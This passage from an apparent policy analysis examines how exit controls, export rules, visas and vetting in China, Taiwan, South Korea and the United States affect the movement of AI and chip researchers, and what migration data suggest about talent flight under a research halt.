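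Manus is useful evidence of how far a government's power can extend, though it is not a case of talent flight in the sense used here, because the founders did not move to Singapore to escape controls on researchers. Moving the headquarters did not put the deal beyond Beijing's reach, and the exit ban worked because the founders were in China when officials imposed it. Chinese founders abroad may conclude that they should move their families out of China and stop visiting. Becoming citizens of another country would also take them outside the new technology provision, though that can take years. Song and Guan explain that Chinese citizens who settle abroad and voluntarily take another nationality automatically lose their Chinese nationality.

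### Whether researchers have responded

Commentators expect the controls to drive people away. Bloomberg suggested that engineers with global ambitions might have to choose between staying home and going abroad earlier in their careers. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* made the same prediction and added that Chinese researchers abroad might decide not to return. Alicia Garcia-Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis whom Prior quotes, expects limits on skilled workers to do more damage than limits on capital.

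None of these sources gives a count of people who left early. Producing one would take time, because studies that track researchers through their papers register a move only after the person has published from a new address. Someone who left Hangzhou in June 2026 might not appear in the data until 2027. The best comparison would be between junior researchers in AI and those in a field without travel controls, before and after May 2026. If people were leaving early, this should show up first among those good enough to expect a place on the list but not yet on it.

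Slightly more evidence exists about returning, and it points the other way. Liu reported in *The returnees* (June 2026) that a growing number of AI researchers were going back to China. In July the South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) listed recent arrivals from several fields, including a Nobel laureate. These people probably made their plans before the approval requirement became public, so their moves show only that the earlier passport reports and travel warnings did not stop everyone. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) reports that few Chinese AI researchers move back from the United States, but its data are from 2025, so they cannot measure the effect of the new controls either. Yen, writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, warns scientists that they may lose the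 freedom to leave if they return, but he does not identify anyone who stayed away for that reason.

The Next Web reports that Moonshot AI and several other start-ups registered overseas were considering reincorporating in mainland China after the Manus decision. Officials had also signalled that companies registered offshore would find it harder to win approval for a domestic stock-market listing. Reincorporating in China would be the opposite of founders fleeing controls, and the start-ups' interest in it suggests that access to Chinese investors and customers can outweigh the fear of control. However, they were only considering the change, and a new registration does not show where anyone works. This evidence also does not cover founders who quietly start their next company in Singapore.

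*The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) quotes Li, a researcher at the Singapore institute RSIS, who thinks elite researchers and founders may still cross borders while students and mid-career engineers move less. Li thinks this would lose "the tacit layer", the know-how that people pick up by working together and seldom write down. But the travel controls reported so far apply to the elite, so if they work, they should restrict the people Li thinks may still travel.

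### Taiwan's approval rule

Taiwan also requires some specialists to get permission to travel, but only for trips to China. Chinese chip firms have recruited in Taiwan for years, offering high pay to engineers who already speak the language. In 2019 Taiwan's Business Weekly estimated that about 3,000 chip engineers had moved to Chinese companies. This was a substantial loss, since Taiwan had about 40,000 engineers in semiconductor research and development at the time.

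In May 2022 Taiwan amended the Act Governing Relations between the People of the Taiwan Area and the Mainland Area. People who work on "national core key technologies" with more than a set level of government funding now need official approval to visit mainland China. The requirement continues for three years after they leave the work or the funding ends. Violators face fines of NT$2 million to NT$10 million, roughly US$65,000 to US$325,000. The government later published a list of these technologies, which includes chip manufacturing at 14 nanometres or below.

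Engineers can therefore check whether their work is covered, which China's AI researchers apparently cannot do. The rule is also much narrower. It leaves engineers free to fly to California or Tokyo, and it requires approval only for those whose projects have qualifying government funding. A broad halt would need to cover privately funded researchers, since private companies do most frontier AI research.

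The legislature also made economic espionage involving core technologies a crime, with a maximum sentence of 12 years, and raised the penalties for Chinese firms that operate in Taiwan without permission. These measures address recruitment within Taiwan, which a travel rule can't prevent because engineers can work for a Chinese employer there without leaving. In March 2025 the Investigation Bureau of Taiwan's justice ministry said it was investigating 11 Chinese companies for illegal recruitment. It accused SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, of using a company registered in Samoa as cover for hiring engineers in Taiwan.

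### South Korea's designated specialists

South Korea relies more on contracts and criminal law. Under a 2022 act on strategic industries, a company that holds a designated technology can ask the government to designate the specialists who handle it. The company can then make agreements with them that limit moves to foreign competitors. If it fears a leak, it can request information about when they enter and leave the country. Designation does not require them to get official permission for a holiday or a conference. Illegally taking a designated strategic technology abroad carries a prison sentence of at least five years.

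Enforcing a contract after someone has left can be slow. A researcher who worked on advanced memory chips at SK hynix left in July 2022 after agreeing not to join a competitor for two years, and later took a job at the American company Micron. A Seoul court ordered him to stop only at the end of February 2024, when less than five months of the two years remained. He faced a penalty of 10 million won a day, about $7,500, if he disobeyed. Under an international halt, a delay that long could give a departing researcher time to pass on most of what a new employer wanted to know.

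Copying can also be hard to detect, because software that monitors downloads does not catch notes written by hand. In December 2025 Seoul prosecutors charged ten people over the alleged transfer of Samsung's memory-chip technology to the Chinese manufacturer CXMT. They accused one former researcher of copying hundreds of manufacturing steps by hand before he left for CXMT in 2016.

### Whether recruitment slowed

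There seems to be no public count of Taiwanese or Korean engineers at Chinese chip firms that covers the years both before and after 2022. The 2019 estimate for Taiwan shows that many had already left, but not how many more would have left without the new rule. Liang Mong-song, the best-known engineer from Taiwan's chip industry to join SMIC, did so five years before the rule passed.

Criminal cases are a poor substitute for such a count, because prosecutions can rise through either more recruitment or better policing. Taiwan's investigators had opened more than 100 cases of suspected illegal recruitment between the end of 2020 and March 2025, which shows that Chinese firms kept trying to recruit there. The alleged copying at Samsung took place six years before South Korea's 2022 act, so it can't be used to judge whether designating specialists works.

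The comparison is harder still because the United States restricted China's access to advanced chipmaking equipment in October 2022. A Taiwanese engineer might have turned down a Chinese offer after that because of the approval rule, the risk of prosecution, or the prospect of working without the best machines, all of which changed that year. The travel and work controls probably made recruitment more expensive and pushed some of it into disguised offices, but there is no good basis for estimating how much.

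### Holding researchers in and stopping their research

The governments of China, Taiwan and South Korea all want their experts to keep working. A DeepSeek engineer who can't get permission to fly to San Francisco can return to the office in Hangzhou and train a better model, as China wants, but that would violate a halt on AI research. An exit control keeps researchers where their own government can watch them, but the government would still have to make them stop the research.

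This difference also makes China a weak test of early departure. In the earlier numerical example, the controls cut the value of staying from 100 to 40, below the 75 the researcher could get abroad. Suppose Chinese travel controls cut it only to 85, because the researcher still has well-paid frontier work. Staying is then better than leaving even if the controls are certain. China could therefore lose very few people under its present rules and many more if it banned their research. The East Germans who left before the Wall had much worse prospects at home.

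China's experience is better evidence of what a government can do than of how researchers would react to a halt. If the reports are right, officials have identified important people at private firms and can restrict their travel. If the Chinese government joined an agreement, it would already have a list of many of the people inspectors wanted to follow. But it reportedly created the list to stop these people from revealing secrets to foreigners. To accept the interviews and audits in the draft agreement, the government would have to allow the contact with foreigners that its travel controls are meant to limit.

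If China stayed outside an agreement, its exit controls might make it a less attractive refuge. The technology provision in Order 841 covers only Chinese citizens, but CISTEC notes that foreigners suspected of crimes can also be barred from leaving, and that this could include people who break export control rules. According to Prior, the US State Department warned Americans in September about exit bans in China. An American or French researcher who moved to Beijing to escape a halt might have trouble leaving, and a Chinese researcher who returned from California would be subject to all of the travel controls. Both would have to weigh that risk against the salary and computing power a Chinese laboratory offered.

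## United States limits on foreign researchers and on work abroad

AI researchers in the United States can travel abroad without government permission, which some of their Chinese counterparts reportedly need. American limits work mainly through export law, which the government has used to deny foreigners in the United States access to particular technology and to stop Americans from helping particular industries abroad. Visa rules determine which foreign researchers can come and how long they can stay.

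### Deemed exports

Under US export rules, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's country (a "deemed export"). A chip company in Texas may need a licence before a Chinese engineer on its staff can open a design file, even if the file never leaves the building. Permanent residents don't count as foreign persons, so the rule mostly affects people on temporary visas.

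The lawyers Khawam and Schnabel explain the procedure in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, published in July 2026. Each licence application covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials check for signs that the technology might be diverted. The employer must keep that person off the controlled work until officials decide. Nationals of partner countries can see some controlled technology without a licence, but Chinese nationals have no comparable exception. Military technology has its own rules, and the government's policy there is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals.

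Defence contractors, chip companies and universities have worked under these rules for decades. AI companies had less reason to worry about them until June 2026, because the Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology.

### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model with added cybersecurity safeguards. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick informed the company by letter that it now needed a licence to give access to either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. According to the Miami Herald, Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil" penalties if the company did not comply.

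Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut both models down for every customer. NDTV, citing a New York Times report, says executives had less than 90 minutes to act and management gave staff several different explanations over the following days.

The government was concerned that Fable 5's safeguards could fail. Researchers at Amazon had found that they could prompt the model to reveal flaws in vulnerable software, and officials feared that foreign military intelligence services would use it to plan attacks. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports the administration's complaint that Anthropic did not take Amazon's warning seriously. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official called the company's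 conduct reckless.

Anthropic gave a very different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said it had seen the technique expose only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without special prompting. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. It argued that if officials withdrew every model with a weakness this small, no company could release a new model.

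In these accounts, neither side accuses Anthropic's foreign employees of doing anything wrong. The employees lost access to systems they had helped build because of a dispute about customers.

The legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. The department had also never required a licence for every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

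Whatever its legal merits, the order took effect within hours, so no foreign researcher could have left ahead of it.

### Eighteen days

On 26 June Lutnick partly lifted the controls. Organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff could use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 remained restricted, so for the next four days Anthropic's foreign employees could lawfully use the more dangerous model but not the version with extra safeguards.

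The department withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, including those on deemed exports, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them before they caused harm. The settlement applied only to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so officials could issue a similar order against another model.

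There is no documented case of anyone resigning, moving abroad or being recruited by a foreign rival because of the order. NDTV reported confusion and some anger inside Anthropic but did not mention anyone leaving.

This is weak evidence that foreign researchers would put up with a lasting exclusion. The controls lasted 18 days, and only 14 for foreign staff who needed Mythos 5, which is less time than most people take to find a job, let alone get a visa. Most of these employees would probably have stayed through June even if they had intended to leave under a permanent rule, because they could still leave later. Any effect would more likely show up over the following year, in the number of foreign researchers who turned down American offers or in a gap between the departure rates of foreign and American staff.

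Other companies feared that they would be next. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company had argued forcefully to the government that American leadership depends on hiring the best people from anywhere. The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026) attributes this account to The Information. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* suggested that applying such a rule to every laboratory might make it illegal to develop frontier models at all, because so many of the developers are foreign.

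That probably goes too far, since companies could apply for licences or reassign staff. But an industry-wide order could greatly slow American development, and people who want a halt might welcome that. The order would not restrain anyone abroad, and it would free many experienced researchers to work there.

A foreign researcher choosing an employer still has to allow for the chance of another order. Khawam and Schnabel cite a report that officials had considered barring foreign employees from frontier models even before June, and dropped the plan after companies objected. In October Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said that export controls could keep AI laboratories in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

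### Vetting people by what they can reach

Khawam and Schnabel want companies to check foreign employees in proportion to the damage each could do. For most, companies would confirm immigration status and check names against government lists. People who query unreleased models or test whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks would face questions about their foreign contacts, travel and finances. The strictest checks would apply to the few who could copy a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) or switch off its safeguards. Companies would vet them much as the government vets people for security clearances, and would keep checking them after they were hired.

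The proposal adapts the plans that defence and chip companies already use to control access to technology. An aerospace company can record who opened which file, but an AI model can produce controlled information that was not in any file. Khawam and Schnabel would therefore have AI companies log what employees ask internal models and what the models produce.

California law hinders the stricter checks. An employer that pays an outside investigator must tell the employee what the inquiry covers, get written consent and offer a copy of the report. Tom Lyons, of an organisation that works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government do the sensitive part of the check and send the company only a recommendation. That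 would protect the government's sources, but a researcher could lose access to their work without learning why.

Even with vetting, some roles would still require a licence for Chinese nationals, and a company might have to exclude them altogether from work in which a model might produce military information. Khawam and Schnabel expect this to affect mainly tests designed to draw out weapons-related answers, and they would leave ordinary access to models open.

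### The case for tighter limits

In War on the Rocks (2025), a writer who has often criticised government secrecy argues for more secrecy. The writer argues that China might overtake the United States in AI through espionage or sabotage, and that there is extensive evidence that it tries to steal from the companies building frontier models. In January 2026, for example, a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems.

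Some members of Congress also worry about government laboratories. The Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee held a hearing on the risks from nationals of certain countries who work at the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories.

The argument is strongest for people who can copy model weights. A new employer needs time and compute to use what a researcher knows, but someone who steals the weights has the finished model. Strict control of the weights therefore makes sense, but it makes sense for American employees too, since they can also be bribed, blackmailed or careless. Nationality matters more if a foreign government can threaten an employee's family at home.

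A ban would be simpler to run than graded vetting, which relies on companies to judge correctly who is risky. A company that is eager to keep a brilliant researcher has an incentive to judge leniently. A ban would avoid that problem, but it would also exclude many honest people.

### Would excluded researchers help competitors?

Khawam and Schnabel warn that shutting out foreigners would push the best researchers toward foreign competitors. They cite China's active recruiting and the fact that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. This shows how much talent the United States could lose, but it isn't an estimate of the likely loss. The closest measurements suggest smaller effects in the same direction. Glennon found that companies that were refused visas hired some workers abroad instead, and the China Initiative seems to have raised departures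 modestly.

How many researchers a rule drives abroad depends largely on how many companies it covers. The June order applied only to Anthropic, so an Indian engineer there could have joined another American laboratory without leaving San Francisco. A rule for the whole industry would remove that option. If it also applied worldwide, as the June order did, a transfer to the company's London office would not help. The engineer could then change fields or join a foreign company, such as Mistral or a Chinese laboratory. Some researchers would move to such companies, but these could not employ every foreigner now at an American frontier laboratory, and many would not want to move to China.

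Excluding researchers also can't remove what they already know. Someone who has spent three years at a frontier laboratory knows which approaches failed, and a competitor could use that knowledge at once, whereas a new graduate turned away before starting work knows nothing secret. A government worried about both spying and talent flight would therefore lose less by limiting new hires than by shutting out current staff.

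### The cryptography request of December 2026

In early December the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Only a small team that coordinated with the agency would continue the work, according to Digg's summary, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). Both companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found.

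The companies said in a joint statement on 5 December that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to prevent their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

The request is closer to the draft agreement's idea of controlled research than anything in the June order, because it would limit a particular line of work to a few known people in contact with the state. But it was only a request, and it covered one speciality at companies with plenty of other projects, so a researcher left off the team could immediately work on something else.

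The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser opposed slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she argued that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, keeping the research to a small American team would delay the spread of these methods only until someone elsewhere found them, which could happen even if no researcher moved.

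### Visas

The United States has sent foreign researchers conflicting signals about whether it wants them. In July 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, largely avoided a question about recruiting the world's best AI talent, as *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* (Kraus, 2025) recounts. That year's National Security Strategy described global talent as undercutting American workers. By August 2026 the White House was promising to attract and keep top foreign talent in fields critical to national security, according to *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (Graham, 2026).

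The largest new obstacle was a $100,000 fee that President Trump imposed by proclamation in September 2025. Employers had to pay it for each new H-1B petition for a skilled worker outside the country. Immigration officials later said it did not apply to people already in the United States who switched from another visa, such as a student visa. A federal judge in Washington upheld the fee in December 2025, and the US Chamber of Commerce, which had sued, appealed. The proclamation set the fee to expire after 12 months unless the president extended it, so whether employers still have to pay depends on both the courts and an extension.

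There seems to be no published estimate of the fee's effect on AI hiring. The effect is probably small at the frontier companies. An H-1B petition lasts up to three years, so over a full term the fee comes to about $33,000 a year, which is little compared with what these companies spend on researchers and chips. They can also avoid the fee by hiring foreign students who are already at American universities. The fee is a much bigger obstacle for a university that wants to bring a young researcher from abroad, because it may exceed the researcher's annual salary. If the fee has diverted AI talent to other countries, it is more likely to have diverted early-career researchers than leaders of frontier projects.

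Ordinary visa rules could matter more than the fee under a halt. A worker on an H-1B visa who loses their job generally has up to 60 days to find another employer, switch visas or leave. A ban on frontier research would end many such jobs at about the same time. Unless the government changed the rules, some of the world's most experienced AI researchers would have to leave the country, possibly for one outside the agreement.

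The 60-day limit might force out researchers who would rather stay, but the government could easily prevent that. It could let them stay for several years without a job in their old field, or give them permanent residence if they moved to permitted research. Neither measure would keep someone in the country who was determined to continue frontier work.

### Americans in China's chip industry

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department issued what Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, calls unprecedented export controls on China's advanced chip industry. US persons, including citizens living abroad, now needed a licence to support the development or production of advanced chips at factories in China. K&L Gates' *US Government Imposes Significant New Export Controls* (2022) explains that the term "US persons" covers citizens, green-card holders and some people with asylum. The rule applied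 to factories making processors at roughly 16 nanometres or below, with separate thresholds for memory chips.

This rule applied to Americans wherever they worked, as did the encryption rules that Vincent Cate ran into on Anguilla. But it was the first time that export controls on China had extended to people as well as companies, and Fortune (2022) reported that it could affect hundreds of executives and professionals. The Wall Street Journal counted 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 Chinese chip companies, according to Mezha.Media. They could get a licence, stop the restricted work, or give up their citizenship. A semiconductor investor quoted by Sixth Tone called the choice "inhuman".

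Employers did much of the enforcing. Naura, a Chinese maker of chip equipment, asked its American engineers to suspend their work. The memory-chip company YMTC asked its American staff to leave, although a senior engineer there said some had been key to its breakthroughs. Fudzilla reported that several Americans had already left, but the total was unclear. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers while it studied the rules. But the US government allowed some Americans to carry on, according to TechSpot's *The US is allowing some Americans to continue working*.

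No public count shows how many people left their jobs because of the rule, or how many gave up American citizenship or residence to stay in their jobs. The 43 executives are only people who might have faced that choice.

American citizens at the equipment maker AMEC responded to the US limits in different ways. Two gave up key technical posts, citing personal reasons, but stayed with the company in other roles, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two execs of China-based chipmaking tools producer resign to meet U.S. requirements*. The founder, Gerald Yin, who had worked for American companies in Silicon Valley and become a US citizen, kept his job and changed his nationality. AMEC's annual report for 2024 listed him as Chinese, and zhangxinyue (2025) reported the change in *China Semiconductor CEO Renounces U.S. Citizenship Amid Intensifying Tech Tensions with Washington*.

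AMEC did not give a reason for Yin's change of nationality, so the 2022 rule is only a likely explanation. In January 2026 the company announced that Yin would sell some of his shares to pay taxes connected with the change, according to Caixin's *From Silicon Valley to Shanghai* (2026). Few employees would lose as much by resigning as the founder of a large company, or could return to an earlier nationality as easily.

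A similar rule could cover citizens who move abroad and continue prohibited research there, which would close a gap in the draft agreement. It could also apply to researchers who were already abroad when the controls began. Researchers could still refuse to comply, but they might then face prosecution if they came home.

Copying the American rule would nevertheless miss many of the most important researchers. A Chinese or French researcher on a temporary visa is covered while in the United States, but not after leaving. Many leading researchers in the United States are foreign, and they are more likely to emigrate than the Americans whom the rule would still bind abroad. An agreement could close much of this gap if every participating state restricted its own citizens wherever they lived. If China and the United States both joined, a Chinese researcher who left California for a third country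 would still be bound by Chinese law.

Enforcement would then depend on the new employer. Chinese chip companies had a strong reason to cooperate in 2022 because they relied on American equipment and hoped to keep buying it. An AI laboratory that needed American chips or cloud services might also dismiss a researcher to protect its supply. A laboratory with enough chips of its own could ignore the rule if its government wanted the work to continue, and that government could offer the researcher citizenship.

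## Where AI researchers move and what they say decides it

A participating state could not tell how many AI researchers its controls had driven out unless it knew how many leave in an ordinary year.

### Counting from author lists

No public register lists the world's AI researchers, so analysts usually start with people who write papers. MacroPolo, an American think tank that closed in 2025, established this approach with its Global AI Talent Tracker. It sampled papers accepted at NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, then used LinkedIn and personal websites to find where each author had earned a first degree, attended graduate school and found work. It used the country of the first degree as a proxy for the country of origin.

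*Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that this stand-in could misclassify up to 20% of people in one sample. For example, a student from Shanghai who took her first degree at Berkeley and then went home would be counted as an American who had moved to China.

Larger studies use catalogues such as OpenAlex, which record the institution printed beside an author's name on each paper. The studies count a change of institution as a move. The catalogue must work out which papers belong to which person, which is hard when thousands of people share a name. Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, explain that abbreviations and varied spellings make this harder. *The myth of the academic superstar* reports that some apparently prolific academics are dozens or even hundreds of people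 merged into one record. If a catalogue merges someone in Shanghai with someone in San Diego, their papers look like the work of one researcher who keeps moving between the two cities.

Unpublished company work causes a different error. A researcher who leaves Stanford for OpenAI and stops publishing drops out of later conference samples, while a classmate who returns to a Chinese university and keeps publishing stays in them. The Economist also points out that Chinese academics often need conference papers to get promoted. Both effects make China's share of the field look larger than it is, and the loss of company researchers from the samples also makes returning home look more common than it is.

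The Economist looked beyond NeurIPS by examining 483 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5. Only 15% had a degree from a Chinese institution, whereas about 35% of NeurIPS authors at American institutions had earned their first degree in China. But the GPT-5 list includes marketing and design staff, and half the researchers on a leaked list from Meta's new "superintelligence lab" were described as being from China. Companies may differ a lot in how much they depend on Chinese researchers.

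### What "30 to 1" counts

In 2025, 30 Chinese AI researchers worked in the United States for every American one in China, down from 46 in 2022. "Chinese" and "American" refer to where researchers earned their first degrees. The 2025 figure comes from *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which the Carnegie Endowment published in September 2026. For it, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang revived MacroPolo's tracker with more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025.

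The ratio compares where people were working, not how many moved that year. It doesn't measure how often Chinese researchers go home, because someone from Wuhan who took a doctorate at MIT and returned to Beijing has a Chinese first degree and a Chinese job, exactly like someone who never left. A New York Times story, republished as The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), reported the ratio as "only one in China made the opposite journey", which could easily lead readers to conclude that Chinese researchers almost never return.

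The ratio also depends on a small number of people with American first degrees working in China. In the Carnegie sample, 57% of authors had a Chinese first degree, and 69% of those worked in China. In a sample of 10,000, that leaves about 1,800 with Chinese first degrees who could have been working in the United States. At a ratio of 30 to 1, at most about 60 people with American first degrees were working in China. With 40 instead, the ratio would have been 45 to 1, almost unchanged from 2022.

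Carnegie reports that China had a net loss of 1,729 researchers "in 2025", but the figure seems to include people who moved in earlier years. It roughly matches the gap between the 57% of authors who took their first degree in China and the 41% who worked there, which suggests that it counts everyone in the sample who had left China and not returned, minus those who had moved there.

The same study put 41% of authors in China and 34% in the United States, compared with 27% and 46% in 2022. The American share fell without an exodus of researchers. Scaling the samples up to the whole conference gives roughly 3,200 authors at American institutions in 2019 and 8,700 in 2025, while the number in China grew from about 600 to 10,500. Between those years, the number of papers NeurIPS accepted quadrupled, and many of the new authors were Chinese graduates who had stayed in China.

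Changes of a few percentage points between editions mean little. The Economist used MacroPolo's method on its own random sample of 600 papers from the same conference and found 37% of authors at Chinese organisations and 32% at American ones. Two Carnegie publications give different American shares for 2022, 42% and 46%.

If the United States and China both joined a halt, the quarter of authors who already worked elsewhere might matter more than how the rest were split between those two countries. South Korea kept 77% of its own graduates, and Singapore had two universities among the 20 institutions with the most NeurIPS talent. Most of these authors have never helped to build a frontier model, but a government outside the agreement could hire them before it recruited anyone from California.

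### A hundred researchers, six years later

A better way to measure departures is to follow the same people over time. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) went back to the 675 authors in MacroPolo's sample from NeurIPS 2019. Of these, 100 had a first degree from China and were studying or working at American institutions at the time. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries.

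That is a loss of about 2.3% a year. The sample is small, so the true six-year loss among such researchers could plausibly be from 8% to 21%. The count also classifies multinational companies by headquarters, so someone who moved to an American company's laboratory in Beijing could appear to have stayed. Under a regime that regulated by territory, that person would count as having left.

These researchers had reasons to leave during the six years, including the China Initiative, proposals to ban Chinese students, visa delays, a pandemic that closed borders, and a growing supply of frontier work at Chinese companies. Most stayed anyway, which suggests that suspicion and bureaucracy alone do not drive most researchers away. But none of these pressures took away their work. Of the 87, 41 had jobs at American companies and 40 were professors.

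The ten who went to China were unusually influential, which an average departure rate would not show. Two founded start-ups, two took leading roles at large technology companies and five became professors at top universities. One of the founders was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and started Moonshot AI in 2023. Its Kimi models are among the best with downloadable weights, and many American start-ups now build on them.

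If both countries had been in a halt, only the three who went elsewhere could have escaped the research ban.

The Economist reports a higher return rate than Sheehan and Zhuang do. Among Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees, 28% had gone back to China by 2025, up from 12% in 2019. The two findings are compatible because The Economist's group includes people who went home as soon as they graduated and leaves out those who joined companies that publish little. A doctoral student at the University of Texas told KrASIA that about 30% of the AI researchers in their circle return, but this is only one person's impression.

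### The people behind DeepSeek's papers

DeepSeek credits hundreds of people on its papers, so outsiders can study its workforce more easily than that of most frontier companies. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used OpenAlex to look up the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. Their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI added two papers, including the V4 paper, which brought the total to 356 people.

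They found affiliations for 271 of these people. Of those, 145 (53.5%) had only ever been at Chinese institutions, slightly less than the 55.2% a year earlier. Among contributors who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China.

The 70.3% can't be used as a return rate for Chinese researchers abroad. The study included only people who had contributed to a paper by a Chinese company, so it mostly missed those who settled permanently in California. The same problem affects the finding that most of the 13 contributors with five or more years in the United States went back.

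Some of the recorded moves probably never happened. The 2025 study lists Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka among the current American employers of DeepSeek's authors. It also shows Liang Wenfeng, the company's founder, moving repeatedly between China and the United States, although he studied and built his businesses in Hangzhou. These entries seem to describe other people with the same names. Of the 49 authors with any American affiliation, 31 had it for a single year, which could mean a visiting studentship or one paper assigned to the wrong person.

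If so, the share of DeepSeek's people with purely Chinese careers is higher than 53.5%. The Economist reports that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model held a degree from outside China. In the update, the 80 contributors with an American affiliation were the most cited in the group, averaging 4,108 citations. Mistaken identity may explain part of that too, because a record that combines two people has both people's citations.

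These lists also include people who aren't scientists. The paper on the V3 model credits 197 people, of whom 148 worked in research and engineering. Most of the others labelled data or handled business and compliance.

Even with these errors, DeepSeek's record weakens the idea that a country needs emigrants from American laboratories to approach the frontier. Ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers had no recorded affiliation outside China. But DeepSeek could hire from the world's largest supply of AI graduates. A small country outside an agreement would lack that supply and might depend much more on researchers from abroad.

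### How many leave in an ordinary year

*A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best long-term baseline. It matches people who earned American doctorates in science and engineering, including AI, between 1980 and 2019 with the papers they published up to 2024. About 10% were publishing from another country five years after graduating, and 25% after 15 years. Among those who wrote dissertations on AI, the 15-year figure was between 20% and 30%.

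That works out at 1.5% to 2.4% a year for AI, which is close to the 2.3% among Sheehan and Zhuang's researchers. In a group of 1,000 American-trained AI researchers, roughly 15 to 24 would therefore move to other countries in a normal year. If five more left after a government introduced controls, nobody could distinguish the increase from chance, even if those five made up one important team.

The baseline covers only people who kept publishing and have at least five papers linked to their names. This leaves a large gap, because many frontier researchers publish little once they join a company. The baseline also combines citizens and foreigners, but departures rise and fall with the foreign share of graduates, which suggests that many of those who leave are foreigners.

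The graduates who left the United States were not the most productive, unlike the Russian developers who emigrated after 2022. Those who stayed for at least five years had 2.5% more publications and about 10% more patent citations per publication. Shvadron and colleagues acknowledge that working in America may itself raise output. Either way, ordinary emigration does not seem to take the best people, although a research ban might.

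### The reasons researchers give

In September and October 2019, Zwetsloot and colleagues sent a survey to 3,030 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, another leading AI conference, and 524 (17%) completed it. In one question, respondents marked which of six factors mattered when they considered moving to another country, and they could mark as many as they liked. Zwetsloot and colleagues also cite an earlier survey of people with AI doctorates from American universities, in which those who chose to leave the United States rated their reasons for leaving.

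| Reason | Important when considering a move (conference authors) | Highly relevant to leaving the US (AI doctorates) |
|---|---|---|
| Professional opportunities | 91% | 58% |
| Lifestyle and culture | 79% | – |
| Political climate | 66% | – |
| Family, friends or other personal ties | 60% | 57% |
| Easy immigration or incentives at the destination | 47% | – |
| Immigration problems in the current country | 24% | 33% |

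Ticks count the people who care about a factor but don't measure how strongly they feel. Professional opportunities come first in both columns, but people who had chosen to leave mentioned family and friends almost as often as professional opportunities. Visas look less important partly because citizens don't need them. Among respondents who lived in the United States but took their first degree elsewhere, 40% said immigration difficulties affected their thinking about moving.

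The six factors did not include colleagues, pay, computing power or freedom to publish. Separate research found that AI doctoral graduates rated colleagues, research interests, technical challenges and room to grow highly when judging jobs. A reasonable ranking would therefore put research opportunities, including colleagues, first, then family, then politics and visas. Lifestyle would be somewhere near the top for people who can choose among good jobs. We can't tell from these answers where pay, computing power and freedom to publish would rank.

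More recent evidence suggests that pay should be listed as a separate factor. Ma mentioned pay at companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot when he explained China's growing appeal to researchers, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026). The Economist interviewed early-career researchers who had recently moved back to China or gone back and forth. Some still thought America had the stronger research environment, and some complained of long hours and fierce competition at Chinese firms. But they said a strong job market, interesting work and being near their families outweighed these drawbacks.

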